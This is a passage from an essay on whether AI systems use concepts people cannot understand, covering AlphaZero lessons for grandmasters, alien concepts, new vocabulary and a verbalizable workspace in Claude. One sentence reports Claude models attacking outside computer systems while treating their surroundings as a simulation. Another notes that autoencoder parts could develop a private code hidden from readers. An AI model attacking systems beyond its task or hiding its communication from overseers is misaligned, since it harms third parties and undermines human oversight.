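The students in the final experiment were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have won world titles. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

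In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero instead puts the bishop on g5 and retreats to e3 only after a black pawn attacks it. The detour helps because the pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

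| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The first version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a failure with a concept that involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected its move in a new puzzle afterwards because it seemed to let Black keep the extra material.

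If the lessons had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would split 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern of rises and falls would give one of at least 0.3. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the published standard error would indicate.

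The study also had no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain could come from learning that the right answer tends to be a strange move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think that players this experienced look for strange moves anyway. The scores may instead understate what the players learned, since in the final test they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

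So the study supports the modest claim that the best players can learn, from a few examples, at least some of the ideas that AlphaZero uses and they miss. It doesn't show that what they learned is the same as what the weights represent.

Nobody gave the grandmasters a name or a description for any concept. Schut and colleagues find it hard to describe the concepts without oversimplifying, and they suggest that a new one may need a new term. In Michelle Kim's article *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, a leading professional similarly explains that learning from AI is less about reasoning through each move than about "developing a gut feeling". People can evidently learn to use a distinction before anyone can state it.

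### What would make a concept alien

A concept that people lacked but could learn is only weakly ineffable, as facts about electrons were in classical Latin. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) define a stronger category in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.) They call a concept alien if a machine uses it and nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. A concept that people can grasp with effort or a good explanation doesn't qualify.

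Researchers may also be able to find a pattern of activations, and change a network's behaviour by altering it, without knowing what it represents. A better guess next year might show that it represents an ordinary concept. A concept is alien only if people could never understand it, so failing to interpret it, for however long, can't prove that it is alien.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe alien concepts as fundamentally incomprehensible, which is a stricter condition than being effectively untranslatable. A concept whose translation filled a billion pages would be effectively untranslatable, but someone with unlimited time could still read the translation. By Hofweber's standard, such a concept would be only de facto ineffable.

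Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that if most of a model's important concepts were alien, their field could not succeed. They therefore propose a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of an intelligence in some "explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. Its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. This is close to Deutsch's view that human minds are universal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for the conjecture and leave the class undefined. Until someone defines it, a defender can dismiss any apparent counterexample by assigning it to a higher class.

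### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people coin words for machine concepts, because they think familiar labels can mislead. For example, researchers found a single activation in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it a sentiment neuron. The name suggests that the model's concept of sentiment is the same as the human one. A new word, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", would remind people that the two probably differ.

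They tried this on a language model by adding a new token and training the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One new word conveyed a limit on the length of an answer, another conveyed how varied a set of answers should be, and a third stood for the model's own notion of a good answer. A person can use the third word in a prompt to see what kind of answer the model rates as good.

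One objection to coining new words is that people can describe any new idea by combining old ones. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy, and that without the word "house" nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse". That is a good reason to coin words, but only for convenience. If nobody could describe a concept even at length, a word for it would be like Hofweber's made-up predicate, which people could repeat without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues seem aware of this, because they expect a new word to succeed only if the concept lies just beyond what people already understand. The grandmasters were good students because AlphaZero's concepts were that close to what they knew. They learned from examples, to which someone could later attach a word.

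### Searching without a concept in mind

Interpretability researchers have so far located representations of places, grammar, sentiment, deception and refusal, all of them familiar concepts. This might suggest that there is little else to find. Pierucci and colleagues' formal argument about finite descriptions leaves open what trained models use. They ask why everything researchers find looks human if there are so many possible ways to represent things, and compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why we have seen no aliens.

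Current methods for interpreting AI systems mainly search for human concepts. Researchers who train a probe, a small program that reads a property from a model's activations, must first label examples of that property. Other methods start from a contrast that somebody chose, or from a written description of a character trait. Even when a method begins without labels, researchers usually judge its results by whether they can name them sensibly.

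Pierucci and colleagues propose to start from the network and leave the question of meaning until later. A candidate should meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the same structure again in different contexts.
- Changing it has a specific effect on the network's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or inconsistent answers, although the structure itself is stable.

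To test the second condition, researchers would strengthen or suppress the structure and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions, since almost any large change alters a network's output. They would also check that the effect holds on new data, because a search through thousands of structures will find some that appear to have an effect by chance.

Pierucci and colleagues report no confirmed examples, and their catalogue is hypothetical. One entry, the "echoid", makes distant words in a text more likely to share a letter, which would be strange to represent but is easy to describe. Another draws the activations for apparently unrelated inputs towards the same region, for no identifiable reason. They also discuss a real incident in which Claude models attacked outside computer systems while describing their surroundings as a simulation, but they explicitly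 decline to treat it as evidence of such a representation.

The third condition is the weak point, because it depends on the researchers' success as much as on the network's strangeness. The Othello network's board representation would have been a fair candidate until Nanda and his colleagues described it in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The programme can therefore list puzzles worth solving, but it can't establish that any of them is unsolvable.

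Such a search is more promising in some systems than in others. Artificial noses represent chemicals by the responses of an array of sensors, which divide up smells differently from human noses. Agents trained together on a shared task also develop their own signals, and Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which those signals worked almost perfectly but people struggled to interpret them. When agents start out communicating in a human language and are then rewarded only for success at the task, their language tends to drift away from ordinary usage.

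Researchers may not need to interpret a discovery to use it. If a pattern of activations reliably precedes a harmful action, an engineer can build an alarm that detects the pattern, or suppress it, before anyone knows what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues expect that control will sometimes have to come before understanding. But an engineer who doesn't know what a pattern means can't predict when else it will appear.

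### What a model is ready to say

A system can also use representations that it can't report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of posture, which the brain constantly adjusts without people being able to notice how. By contrast, people can describe a plan to go shopping and reason with it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a similar division inside Claude. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect the words that the model goes on to produce, averaged over many contexts. It is named after the mathematical term for a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. For example, if a change in one direction usually makes "Paris" more likely to appear later, then activations that lie far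 in that direction indicate that the model is "poised to verbalize" Paris, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) puts it. The model may still never write the word.

The researchers call the set of representations that the lens finds the J-space. According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, it lies in a band of the model's middle layers. The comparison to a workspace comes from global workspace theory, which holds that only a small selection of what the brain processes becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning. According to a summary of the paper by the company Apolo, the J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variation in the model's activations.

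The other 95% or so isn't necessarily alien. The percentage measures variation, not the number of concepts, and a few activations that swing widely can account for much of that variation while carrying little information. More importantly, someone else may easily describe what a system can't report. A physiologist can explain how people keep their balance, even to someone who has never thought about it. Researchers could read the board from the Othello network's activations, though the network couldn't produce a word about it.

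Natural language autoencoders, the method that found "rabbit" in Claude's activations before the model wrote the line, offer another way to measure the gap. One part of the system describes a list of activations in words, and another part tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. The more accurate the rebuilt list, the more information the description preserved.

If the rebuilt lists accounted for 70% of the variation, the remaining 30% could be noise, detail that would fit into a longer text, or distinctions that no text could express. Even a high score wouldn't show that a human reader could find the information that the second part recovers from the description, because the two parts learn together and could come to use certain phrases as a private code.

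### A proof that people could follow

The best evidence that people can understand new ideas found by machines comes from mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and four points that form two unit equilateral triangles with a shared side give five. Mathematicians long conjectured that for large n the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01.

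Pierucci and colleagues report that in 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this conjecture on its own, and that mathematicians outside the company checked and analysed its argument. Nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers, published a paper commenting on the disproof.

People had failed to find this proof for decades, but they could follow it once they had it. Grandmasters had a similar experience with AlphaZero's moves, but the proof is much stronger evidence because people can check every step. It counts heavily against the idea that people will be unable to understand whatever machines discover that people could not have found themselves.

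But a proof can test only part of that idea, because mathematicians designed the language in which it is written. Each step has to follow from stated rules, and each new term needs a definition in terms of earlier ones, so any concept that appears in a proof is one that people can express. If the model also relied on some distinction that it couldn't put into this language, the distinction might have affected which steps it tried without leaving a trace in the result. The mathematicians who checked the argument know why it works, but they needn't know how the model came to look in the right place. (Human mathematicians can't always explain where their ideas came from either.)

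A computer program can also check a proof that nobody understands. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether more and more proofs will be checked without being understood, and they mention OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. About ten thousand agents worked on it and exchanged millions of messages, and the result included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A future proof might be a billion lines long, with every line easy to follow but the whole too much for anyone to take in.
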